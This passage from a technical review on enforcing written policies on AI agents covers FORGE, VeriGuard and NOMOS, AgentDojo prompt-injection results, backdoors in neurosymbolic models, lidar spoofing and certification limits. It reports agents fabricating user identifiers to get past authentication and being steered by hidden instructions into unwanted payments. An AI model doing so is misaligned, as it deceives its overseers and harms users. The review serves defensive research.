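`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`

FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside the company if the action may carry secret data and untrusted text may have influenced it. FORGE keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced which later events, so it can derive `Tainted` even when the influence passed through several agents.

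The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts describe events faithfully. Palumbo and colleagues add that a language model's translation of the policy into Datalog has no formal guarantee, so people must validate it before use. Some predicates also depend on a language model at run time. In one deployment, an assistant is allowed to tell a manager when its owner is busy but not why, and a model checks whether each reply reveals a reason. If the model misses a mention of a doctor's appointment, the gate sends the reply.

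VeriGuard adds a proof. As Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe it, a language model writes a policy function p in Python together with a contract, and a program verifier tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post}

Under the contract, if the conditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the conditions C_post must hold when it finishes. Because a language model writes both the function and the contract, the same misreading can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say that the user has to check the contract by hand.

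Another language model fills in the function's arguments each time the gate runs. The developers' instructions to the policy-writing model include an example of this step, in which the request is to email "Dona Jhonson". The text contains no address for her, but the example output contains dona@example.com. A gate that permits only certain addresses would then check an address the model had guessed.

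VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero on a benchmark of agent security. Asking a language model whether each action complied also reduced them to zero, so the result does not show what the proof contributed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents finished 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% under the language model check.

### How NOMOS turns a sentence into a rule

Yu and colleagues dispensed with provers and solvers to find out what goes wrong when a deterministic program enforces rules that a language model extracted. Their compiler works in four passes:

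- PARSE splits the policy into clauses, using ordinary code.
- EXTRACT has a language model turn the clauses into candidate rules. The model must choose each condition from a fixed list. This pass runs five times.
- RESOLVE compares each candidate with the list of available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. A candidate then needs a majority across the five runs.
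- MATERIALIZE writes the surviving rules to a file, each with the sentence it came from, along with a record of every repair and rejection.

A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition is true. If a fact is missing, a precondition therefore blocks the call, but a prohibition lets it through.

The gate takes facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores the agent's claims. If a malicious email contains the words "the user has approved this transfer" and the agent repeats them, the gate still records no approval. The agent's language model therefore doesn't translate the facts, but some code still has to interpret what the user wrote.

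Each confirmation covers one change. In one test, the customer agreed to a booking, but the booking call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking the customer, and the gate blocked the second call because the failed one had used up the confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a human.

### A rule that blocked authentication until the user had authenticated

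The shop's policy requires the agent to identify each customer at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and postcode. EXTRACT turned this into

block every tool while `user_not_authenticated`

Only `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip` can authenticate a customer, and "every tool" includes both. Every customer starts out unauthenticated, so the gate would block both tools, the customer would stay unauthenticated, and the agent could do nothing for them. A human employee would understand that the identity check has to come first, but a gate applies the rule as written. The rule would still pass a proof of safety, because no unauthenticated person could ever change an order.

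The repair is a subtraction. Let T be the set of tools a rule blocks and E the set of tools that can clear its condition. RESOLVE replaces T with

T \ E

which is T without the members of E. The repaired rule blocks ten tools and leaves the two lookups free. RESOLVE doesn't need to understand authentication for this, because a person has prepared a table of the tools that can clear each condition.

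The other structural checks also compare names. The table gives the number of candidate rules with each defect.

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would clear its condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can clear | 5 | 0 |
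| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The candidates come from five readings of the same policy, so one misunderstanding can count several times. After Yu and colleagues merged duplicates, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained. The defects still matter, because when they switched off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the 14 final airline rules and 3 of the 5 final shop rules could not function.

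Rules extracted by a stronger language model still needed checking. One rule from a frontier model required authentication for all 14 of the airline's tools, but none of those tools performs authentication, so the gate would have refused every call. The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it will pass two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

### Fewer violations, and fewer changes

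Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because using the gate's own rules would have been circular. Among calls that changed a record, the share that violated these rules fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) at the airline and from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582) at the shop.

With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks. Its chance of succeeding at a task three times in a row rose from 23% to 37%. An improper cancellation leaves the airline's records in the wrong state, which the benchmark scores as a failure, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to get the task right. The shop agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, and its success rate did not differ significantly.

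The compiled airline rules performed about as well as the hand-written ones. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks on a single attempt with the compiled rules, 42.8% with the hand-written rules, and 46.4% with rules that a frontier model extracted.

Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One clause restricts where refunds may go, and the other allows exchanges only for a different version of the product. When a compiler misses a clause, the gate doesn't enforce it and raises no error.

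### The legitimate work that the gate refused

Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Its four suites of tasks cover banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each suite, and they knew what the attacks were when they did. The τ²-bench results don't have this weakness, because that benchmark comes with its own policies.

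| Suite | Successful attacks without and with the gate | Tasks completed without and with the gate, when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The losses in the banking and travel suites could be due to chance, since those suites have only 16 and 20 tasks. The losses in the other two suites are too large to be explained by chance.

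Most of the loss comes from one kind of rule, which allows the agent to act only on people, addresses and files that the user named. This rule stops the agent from messaging an attacker whose address it found in a document. It also blocks normal Slack requests, such as sending a summary to a channel the agent found in the workspace, because the user named neither recipient. The loss is smaller in banking because users usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. Even there, the gate blocked a bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

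FORGE has a similar drawback. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% with rules about where each value came from, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### One missing letter and a rule that never fires

Before settling on the Slack, travel and office rules, Yu and colleagues compiled the three policies without one structural check, which compares a rule's condition with the arguments its tools accept. The compiler attached a condition called `recipient_unknown` to many tools. This condition reads an argument named `recipient`, but the email tool lists its addressees under `recipients`, and the Slack tools for posting in a channel have no argument for a recipient.

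The AgentDojo version of the gate treats a condition as false if its argument is missing, so the rule, which was a prohibition, never blocked anything. The τ²-bench version handles missing arguments differently, and the same translation error would have blocked the tool permanently.

With the check, the share of cases in which attackers got a malicious call through fell from 14.3% to 0.0% for Slack, from 2.1% to 0.7% for travel and from 7.3% to 0.0% for office work. In the unchecked office rules, five of the six links between a rule and a tool did nothing, and attacks succeeded about as often as with no gate. The comparison is cleanest for Slack, where the two sets of rules differ only by the repair, while the travel and office rules came from separate extractions. However, when the researchers replayed the recorded attacks, the repair blocked a malicious call in every case where an attack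 had got through.

The repair replaced `recipient_unknown` with a broader condition that checks any kind of target. This made the Slack rule effective but reduced the share of ordinary Slack tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Mistakes that only a reader of the policy can see

All these checks work on names, so they can detect a rule that refers to the wrong argument or blocks the tool it needs, but not a rule that works properly and means something different from the policy clause it was compiled from.

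A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

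Replay detects a rule that blocks nearly everything, but can miss a smaller mistake. The basic economy rule blocks every use of the tool for changing flights. The agent also uses that tool for cabin upgrades that leave the flights unchanged, which another clause allows even for basic economy. Replay did not flag the rule, but a later audit found four legitimate upgrades that the rule refused. The hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed it. The checker also counted ten such upgrades among the 234 violations by the agent without a gate.

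A compiled rule can also be weaker than the policy clause it came from. The travel policy allows calendar events only if the user requested their title and participants, but the compiled rule requires only that the user asked for some change. One user had asked the agent to send an email, which satisfied the rule, so the gate let a malicious instruction create a calendar event. In another extraction from the same policy, the compiler produced a stricter condition that would have blocked the event.

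Even a well-chosen rule depends on code that decides whether its condition is true. The gate classifies a file as "named by the user" if the file's number appears in the request. In one office case, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the request contained a numbered list, and therefore the number 1. The fact translation was wrong even though no language model was involved.

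### Payments to a known payee

The banking policy allows payments to anyone the user named or had dealt with before. The gate blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases an attack still caused an unwanted payment. The hidden instruction asked the agent to send the attacker a payment that included the account number of a friend the user had recently had pizza with. In most of the eight cases, the agent paid the friend instead.

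The payee rule correctly implemented its clause. The friend was in the transaction history, and the clause permits payments to anyone in that history for any reason, so a better translation would still allow the payment. Blocking it would mean changing the policy. For instance, the policy could require the user to name each payee, but the agent could then no longer handle a request to pay the usual bill.

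The payments did break another clause of the policy, which banned changes the user had not asked for. But the formal version of that clause treats any payment to a known payee as requested. The eight payments therefore expose both a gap in the clause about payees and a weak translation of the clause about requests. Yu and colleagues say that closing the hole would take a rule that ties each payment to a request for that specific payment, which they have not tested. The payments can be large. In one attack, an agent running Llama 3.3 70B sent four payments of $10,000 to known payees when the user had only asked a question.

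Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define this kind of gap precisely. A policy has a gap if there is a situation s and an action a for which

written(s, a) ≠ required(s, a)

where each side is either "permit" or "deny". An agent can fail by breaking the written policy, or by following it when it differs from what the organisation needs. Enforcement systems such as FORGE and VeriGuard address only the former.

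Their examples come from tasks in τ²-bench whose expected answers contradict the written policy. The shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the same product, but the expected answer for a customer with a broken chair is an identical replacement. A rule that matched the policy would block this exchange, and the checker that Yu and colleagues used counts such exchanges as violations. Others regard these contradictions as errors in the benchmark's answers, but Choi and colleagues deliberately treat the answers as what the shop really wants. Only the policy's owner can settle which is right, as with Ryanair's delay rule.

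### When a text and a formal policy agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for faithful rule translation, called *mutual entailment*. The text N and the formal policy P must agree on every authorisation decision. In symbols, for every state s that the system can reach and every action a,

N(s, a) = P(s, a)

The criterion excludes both false permits and false refusals, but it covers only the translation from text to rules. The payee clause meets the criterion because the text and its rule allow the same payments to the friend.

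A computer can calculate P(s, a), but it cannot calculate N(s, a) exactly, because N is written in English. A person or model has to read the text and decide, and that reading can go wrong in the same ways as the original translation. According to the paper, any automated check of the criterion is therefore itself probabilistic.

Sometimes N(s, a) has no single value. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of an action and get a "yes" before changing a booking. FORGE's rule for this sentence accepts a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation. The NOMOS rule requires a new "yes" for each change. A third reading lets one "yes" cover all the changes the agent has just announced, which makes the violation rate without a gate 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

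Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of 160 calls that their checker had judged. Claude and the checker disagreed on 77. Claude got recorded facts wrong in 30 of these, such as whether a flight had already departed. Another 43 depended on how to read the confirmation clause. The checker was wrong in three, and one remained unresolved.

Since nobody can check the criterion directly, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three ways to relax it, each still an open research problem. Designers could fix the vocabulary in advance, including what counts as "sensitive" and which websites are trusted. They could restrict how people write the text and the rules, to make comparisons more reliable. Or they could build translators with a limit on how far the rules may differ from the text.

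NOMOS uses a fixed vocabulary, which makes its structural checks possible but limits what its rules can express. The original list of conditions for AgentDojo had none for web addresses, so the compiler could not express part of the Slack policy. With that list, 18.1% of attacks succeeded until a person added the missing conditions and the compiler checked their arguments.

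## What happens when an attacker chooses the input

The attacks on compiled gates came from a benchmark with a fixed set of malicious instructions. A real attacker can study a refusal, change the message and try again.

### From a clean test to a thousand attempts

Suppose the airline tests its refund system on 1,000 ordinary messages and finds no false permits. Like GPT-OSS's perfect score on airline fees, this result doesn't rule out errors. The airline can say with 95% confidence only that the false-permit rate on such messages is at most about 0.3%, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

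If the rate really is 0.3%, a dishonest customer who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong refund. To cut that chance to 5%, the airline would need a rate of about 0.005%, and showing this would take some 58,000 clean test messages. It is easier to limit the number of attempts. With ten attempts at 0.3%, the customer's chance is about 3%.

The true rate may be far below 0.3%, which is only the highest rate that fits the test. But the calculation also assumes that the attacker writes like an ordinary customer and learns nothing from refusals. Write D(x) for the probability that an ordinary customer sends message x, and let F(x) be 1 if x causes a false permit and 0 otherwise. The test estimates the average

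P(F) = Σ D(x) F(x)

A strange message that no ordinary customer would send adds almost nothing to this sum, even if it fools the extractor every time. The attacker needs only one message with F(x) = 1 and can then reuse it. The bound on wrongful approvals, P(W) ≤ P(F) + P(O), still holds during an attack, but P(F) must then be measured over the attacker's messages, which the airline has no sample of.

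Systems with similar error rates on ordinary inputs can perform very differently under attack. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, trained models to count the 3s and 4s among five images of handwritten digits. A plain neural network was right 97.5% of the time and a neurosymbolic model 98.5%. Small, deliberately misleading changes to the images reduced the plain network's accuracy by 31% and the neurosymbolic model's by 7%.

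### Altered inputs, corrupted training and plain lies

An attacker can alter an input while the system runs, as Alice did by adding an instruction to her insurance claim. An attacker can also corrupt the extractor's training examples before the system is in use. In both cases the symbols no longer match the input's content, so a more robust extractor would help.

Accurate translation would not protect the insurer against a lie. If Alice falsely claimed that Tom is her brother, the extractor would translate the false statement faithfully. The insurer needs evidence from outside the claim, such as a birth record.

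The false statement can also come from the AI agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes a simulated customer-service experiment in which a gate blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they made up user identifiers to get past authentication. An identifier is already a symbol, so it can't be mistranslated. A gate can catch a made-up one only by comparing it with a list of real customers, and Dantas and colleagues found no system in their review that does this. The experimental results come from a single study of two openly available models.

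Adding logical rules to a neural network sometimes helps it handle altered inputs and sometimes hurts. Richards and colleagues trained models in Scallop, a programming language for training a neural network together with logical rules, and compared each one with a plain network that used the same image or sound processing. Their attacker had full knowledge of the model, including its rules. The table gives each model's ordinary accuracy and the share of that accuracy it lost under attack. Attack strength varied between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

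| Task | Plain network | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 98.4%, lost 8% | 98.6%, lost 5% |
| Adding three digits | 97.5%, lost 18% | 97.8%, lost 7% |
| Identifying leaves | 86.3%, lost 60% | 81–85%, lost 68–79% |
| Recognising spoken words | 86.2%, lost 66% | 85–88%, lost 81–87% |
| Classifying photographs | 77.2%, lost 97% | 71–72%, lost 94–97% |

In the addition tasks, the rules do the exact arithmetic that the plain network has to learn, and an attacker cannot introduce errors into that step. The leaf rules combine a leaf's shape, edge and texture, which the network must still recognise. A mistake about any one of them can change the answer, which may be why the rules made the leaf model more vulnerable.

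Irrelevant text can also disturb translation into logic. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding such text lowered accuracy by 4% to 11% for methods that translate a problem for a solver. The accuracy of language models that reasoned directly in English stayed at 73% to 74%. Distracting text did much less harm to the airline decisions that Nair and colleagues tested, perhaps because their extractor only had to fill in a form. Neither experiment involved an attacker who tailored the text to the system.

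### Backdoors that the rules let through

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally unless an input contains a *trigger*, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen.

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, tested whether logical rules prevent this. They used DeepProbLog, a widely used neurosymbolic system, and compared it with neural networks that had the same image-processing part, training data and training procedure. In DeepProbLog, the network assigns a probability p(z | x) to each symbol z that the image x might show. The rules then combine z with a known fact c, and the probability of an answer y is

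P(y | x, c) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every z for which the rules derive y from z and c

There were four tasks:

- adding a handwritten digit to a number supplied as a symbol;
- multiplying a handwritten digit by such a number;
- identifying a piece of clothing that must go with a second, known item;
- choosing a car's actions from a traffic scene, using 21 yes-or-no facts such as whether a light is red.

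The attacker put a trigger and a false answer in a tenth of the training examples, but could not change the rules or the known facts. The experiments used four kinds of trigger, each meant to produce either one chosen answer or any wrong answer, for a total of eight settings.

The next table gives the results for the patch trigger when the attacker wanted a particular answer. An attack succeeded if the trigger turned a correct answer into the chosen one. The last column gives the upper limit that the rules place on the attack, as the researchers calculated it.

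| Answer the attacker wants | Plain network | DeepProbLog | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 0, 9 or 13 | 99.8–99.9% | 7.9–10.1% | 10.0–10.5% |
| Product of 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Product of 1, 24 or 81 | 80.1–80.7% | 7.3–10.0% | 10.0–10.3% |
| Product of 13 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Bag or trousers | 99.9% | 81.5–81.6% | 81.0–81.2% |
| Ankle boot or T-shirt | 99.4–99.9% | 56.7–58.8% | 56.6–60.5% |
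| Drive forward, stop, or take no action | 97.9–99.6% | 97.3–99.3% | 100% |
| Drive forward and stop at once | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the other triggers, a slight warping of the image and an artificial reflection, had similar results, although warping worked only about half the time in the driving task, with or without rules. The fourth trigger failed against both types of model in the arithmetic tasks.

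The backdoors did not reduce DeepProbLog's accuracy on ordinary arithmetic, which stayed at 98% to 99%. A buyer who tested it on clean images would not have noticed the backdoors.

### Reachability in a sum of two digits

Corallo and colleagues call the ceiling in the table *reachability*. An answer is reachable if the attacker can cause some set of symbols from which the rules would produce it. Suppose the attacker wants the system to answer 13. If the supplied number is 8, the network has to output a 5. If the supplied number is 3, the network would have to output a 10, which is not a digit, so the rules cannot produce 13.

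The trigger is in the image and cannot adapt to the supplied number. If it always makes the network report a 5, the answer is 13 only when the supplied number happens to be 8, which is about one time in ten. In general, the reachability of an answer y is

R(y) = max over z of Pr(the rules derive y from z and c)

where the probability is over the known facts c in the test. The attacker picks the symbol z that works with the largest share of them.

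A product of 0 has a reachability of 100%, because if one digit is reported as 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is. A product of 13 has a reachability of zero, because no two digits multiply to 13. The researchers describe R as an upper limit on an attack's success, but this assumes that the trigger always produces the same symbol. For bags, the measured success rate of 81.6% is slightly above the calculated limit of 81.2%.

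If the attacker could alter both digit images, they could produce any sum from 0 to 18. The driving task has the same weakness because all 21 facts come from one image. Its rules blocked only the command to drive forward and stop at the same time, which no car could carry out. An attacker who wants a car to run a red light needs the system to answer "forward", which the rules allow whenever the symbols describe a clear road.

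The rules helped less when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. If the digit is 5 and the supplied number is 8, a network that reports a 6 produces 14, which is wrong but consistent with the rules of addition. With the patch trigger, these attacks succeeded 92.6% of the time against DeepProbLog and 98.4% against the plain network in the addition task. In the driving task, the figures were 95.7% and 94.6%. The warping trigger succeeded more often against DeepProbLog (86.4%) than against the plain network (55.6%) in the addition task.

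Multiplication was the exception, with the reflection trigger succeeding 12.7% of the time with the rules and 91.2% without them. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers. Their choice of false answers probably contributed too, since they trained the model towards the next answer on the list. For example, the answer after 48 on the list is not a multiple of 8, so the rules could not produce it when the supplied number was 8.

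The rules also did not stop the network from learning the trigger. When only 1% of the training examples were corrupt, images with the trigger formed a separate group inside DeepProbLog's network, earlier than in the plain network. The backdoor therefore remains in the extractor even when the rules block its effect, and it could start working if someone reused the extractor with different rules.

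A useful gate must approve some set of facts. If every fact in a refund decision comes from the customer's message, the customer may be able to supply that whole set. If the rule also requires the airline's own records to list the flight as cancelled, a message can win a refund only for a flight those records list as cancelled. The purchase order protects the company that pays Northgate Paper in the same way. Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted facts of this kind but haven't tested the idea. Their experiments cover one neurosymbolic system and fairly simple images, and they note that an attacker who could also corrupt the labels of individual symbols might do more damage.

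### Right answers from wrong symbols

DeepProbLog learns its symbols indirectly, because its training data contain the correct sum but not the digit each image shows. This can lead to a *reasoning shortcut*, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines as accurate answers that obey the rules but rest on incorrectly learned symbols. The driving network that represents pedestrians as red lights is an example.

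They also describe a shortcut in an addition task. Suppose the training set has only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A network could report the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Both sums come out right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The mistake appears only with a new pair, such as 4 and 2, for which this network would answer 7 instead of 6.

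More training examples would correct how the network reads digits. If the training set includes two 4s with the answer 8, the network has to report each of them as a 4. But no number of examples would teach it to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because the car must stop for both. Someone has to check the symbols directly.

Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts undermine proofs about such systems. An engineer may prove that a car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true, but the proof does not cover people in the road if the network has learned to represent them with another symbol.

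Shortcuts may also make attacks easier. In another test by Richards and colleagues, models had to decide whether a path connected dots in a small image. The neurosymbolic models were supposed to report the positions of the dots and the links between them. Instead, they signaled the answer by switching a single dot on or off in the same region of every image. Both they and the plain network were about 73% accurate without an attack, but an attack removed 97% to 99% of the neurosymbolic models' accuracy and 71% of the plain network's. This one task doesn't prove that the shortcut caused the weakness. The researchers could at least see the shortcut in the reported dots, which a plain network doesn't provide.

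In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) call learning good symbols "a far-from-solved problem". In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) report that a few labelled examples can effectively prevent shortcuts if training also accounts for how closely each new input resembles them.

A general-purpose language model that fills in a refund form has not learned its symbols this way. But an airline could create the problem by training its extractor only on whether the final refund decisions were right.

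### A van in the wrong place

Autonomous vehicles often combine a camera with *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light. An attacker who falsifies the lidar's measurements can make an object appear somewhere else. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) shows that such an attack can shift a car's apparent position by more than 40 metres while the shifted position still overlaps almost perfectly with the car in the camera image.

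The camera doesn't expose the attack because it mainly measures direction, and only the lidar measures distance well. If the attacker makes a car appear farther away in the lidar data along the same line of sight, it stays in the same part of the picture, so a program that compares the two sensors' outlines finds that they agree. A rule such as "brake if a vehicle is within 30 metres" would then use a false distance.

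Hardening the lidar's neural network against small disturbances wouldn't help much, because designers want it to recognise a car wherever the car is. A convincing car in a false position still looks like a car. The extractor translates the false reading faithfully, as an insurer's extractor would translate Alice's lie about Tom.

Hallyburton and Pajic propose comparing relationships between objects instead of outlines. A vision-language model describes the camera image in statements such as "the van is in front of the truck", while geometric rules derive similar statements from the lidar data. In a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the two descriptions agreed until an attack moved the van. They then contradicted each other about the van and the truck.

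The researchers present this as a feasibility study and describe one scene in detail, but give no detection or false-alarm rates. If the descriptions are coarse, the method might miss a false position that still puts the van in front of the truck. The method also relies on the vision-language model to describe the camera image correctly, which adds another extractor to the trusted base.

### What a certified extractor guarantees

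One reply to these attacks is to prove something about the extractor too. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, do this for a neural network and its rules together. They consider every image x′ that differs from the original image x by at most ε in each pixel value,

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

and try to prove that none of these images can change the system's result.

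A computer cannot test each image separately, so the method gives every pixel a range of possible values. It then calculates a range for the output of each part of the network, layer by layer, and does the same for the rules, which it has converted into additions, subtractions and multiplications. The ranges are a sound over-approximation, meaning that they include every value that could occur and possibly some that could not. If even the worst value in the final range is acceptable, the result is certified, but a failure to certify doesn't show that a successful attack exists.

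Their driving example has two rules. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either brake or accelerate but not both. The probability that the networks' outputs satisfy these rules is

p = (1 − p(car in front)) × (1 − p(red light)) × p(accelerate) + p(brake)

An image counts as robust if p stays above 0.5 for every permitted change. For example, if p(brake) can't fall below 0.6, then p can't either, and the image is certified.

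The researchers tested two six-layer networks on dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels. On ordinary images, the network that detects lights and cars was 97.2% accurate, and the one that selects an action was 96.3% accurate.

| Largest change to a pixel value (ε) | Share of images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file differ by about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of that, so any edit to the pixels in such a file leaves the certified range. Most of the image attacks by Richards and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.03.

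The certificate for the driving system also doesn't establish that its symbols are true. Suppose the light is red, but the networks output 0 for p(red light), p(car in front) and p(brake), and 1 for p(accelerate). Then p is 1, so the outputs fully satisfy both rules while the car drives through the light. If the networks make the same mistake for every nearby image, the original image is certified too.

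In a second experiment, on adding handwritten digits, the certificate did cover the correct answer. With changes of up to 0.001, the method certified 90.6% of sums of two digits and 76.7% of sums of five. It also scales much better than exact methods. It took about 0.09 seconds on a driving image, whereas an exact tool took 314 seconds on average to verify just the network that recognises one digit. Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks with certification in mind would let the method certify results under much larger changes.

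That would still leave out backdoor triggers that strongly change part of an image, and sensor attacks that move whole objects. For text, it's hard even to define a small change, because adding "not" to a customer's message can reverse its meaning. An image certified on arrival may also already contain the attack, in which case the certificate would show only that slightly different versions of the altered image give the same result.

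### Attacks that researchers have not tried

Dantas and colleagues looked for adversarial tests of complete verification pipelines, from the written requirement to the blocked action, and described such tests as "systematically absent". Of the seven verification and enforcement systems they compare in detail, they credit only Meta's LlamaFirewall with an explicit evaluation against attackers. LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate on an agent benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%, but it relies on several layers of detectors rather than a proof.

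The comparison is somewhat too harsh because it lists VeriGuard as untested in this respect, although its developers ran it against a benchmark of attacks. The main search also ended in May 2026. But tests like VeriGuard's measure whether ready-made attacks lead an agent to do something forbidden, not what happens when an attacker studies the translation step and writes inputs for it.

Dantas and colleagues recommend red teaming the whole pipeline, including the language models that write the formal rules. The airline could test its refund gate by hiring people to seek refunds they aren't owed, letting them learn from each refusal, and counting how many attempts they need to succeed.

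## Bugs found in software that had been proved correct

Thorough attacks on AI gates are rare, but researchers have looked for faults in other verified programs since at least 2011. Those programs also have a translation layer, which is code outside the proof that turns bytes from a network or a file into the values the proved code works on, and turns the results back into bytes.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

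A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can survive the loss of one. The servers follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, and programmers often make mistakes when implementing such protocols. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and the specifications and wrote tests. They also built a *fuzzer*, a program that subjects a system to unusual conditions. It duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

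They found 16 bugs:

| System | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The connecting code carries data between the proved program and the network, the disk and the clients. Nine of its 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. The parts where the researchers found bugs are typically a few hundred lines long, while the complete systems have between 20,000 and 54,000 lines.

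The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols, though they looked specifically for them. One of the 11 bugs did occur in code generated from a proved function. The function ran out of stack memory when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't model memory use.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the bug totals of verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have many more users. They suggest they found no bugs in the proved protocols because a mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake, whereas a single mistake in the connecting code is enough to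 cause a failure.

### One request that became two

One of Verdi's bugs allowed a client to inject commands, much like an instruction injected into an insurance claim. Verdi's servers store values under keys, and a client can send a request such as `GET key1`. The connecting code wrote requests as text, with spaces between the parts and a line break at the end, but it had no way to mark a space or line break as part of a key. Text after a line break in a key could therefore be read as a new request.

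1. A client requests the value of a single, very odd key, which consists of `key1`, some filler, a line break, two numbers and `GET key2`.
2. The connecting code copies the key into the message unchanged.
3. The receiving code splits the message at the line break and finds two requests, one for `key1` and one for `key2`.
4. The proved code handles both correctly and returns `value1` and `value2`.
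5. The client expects one answer, so it takes `value1` and leaves `value2` waiting.
6. When the client next asks for `key1`, it receives `value2`. From then on, every answer belongs to the previous request.

The proved protocol handled both requests correctly, but the client had sent only one. Fonseca and colleagues suggest prefixing each argument with its length, so that the server treats exactly that many characters as data.

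Chapar's developers proved their algorithm correct for a network that never loses or duplicates messages, then connected it to a network that does both. A duplicated packet could make a server reapply an old update and overwrite a newer one. The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model requires. The KRACK flaw in Wi-Fi also arose in a protocol that researchers had proved secure under a simplified model.

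The two specification bugs would have let faulty programs pass. IronFleet's program filtered out repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In one of Chapar's example programs, a check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check, like the rule about tool calls in the PocketFlow experiment, could never fail.

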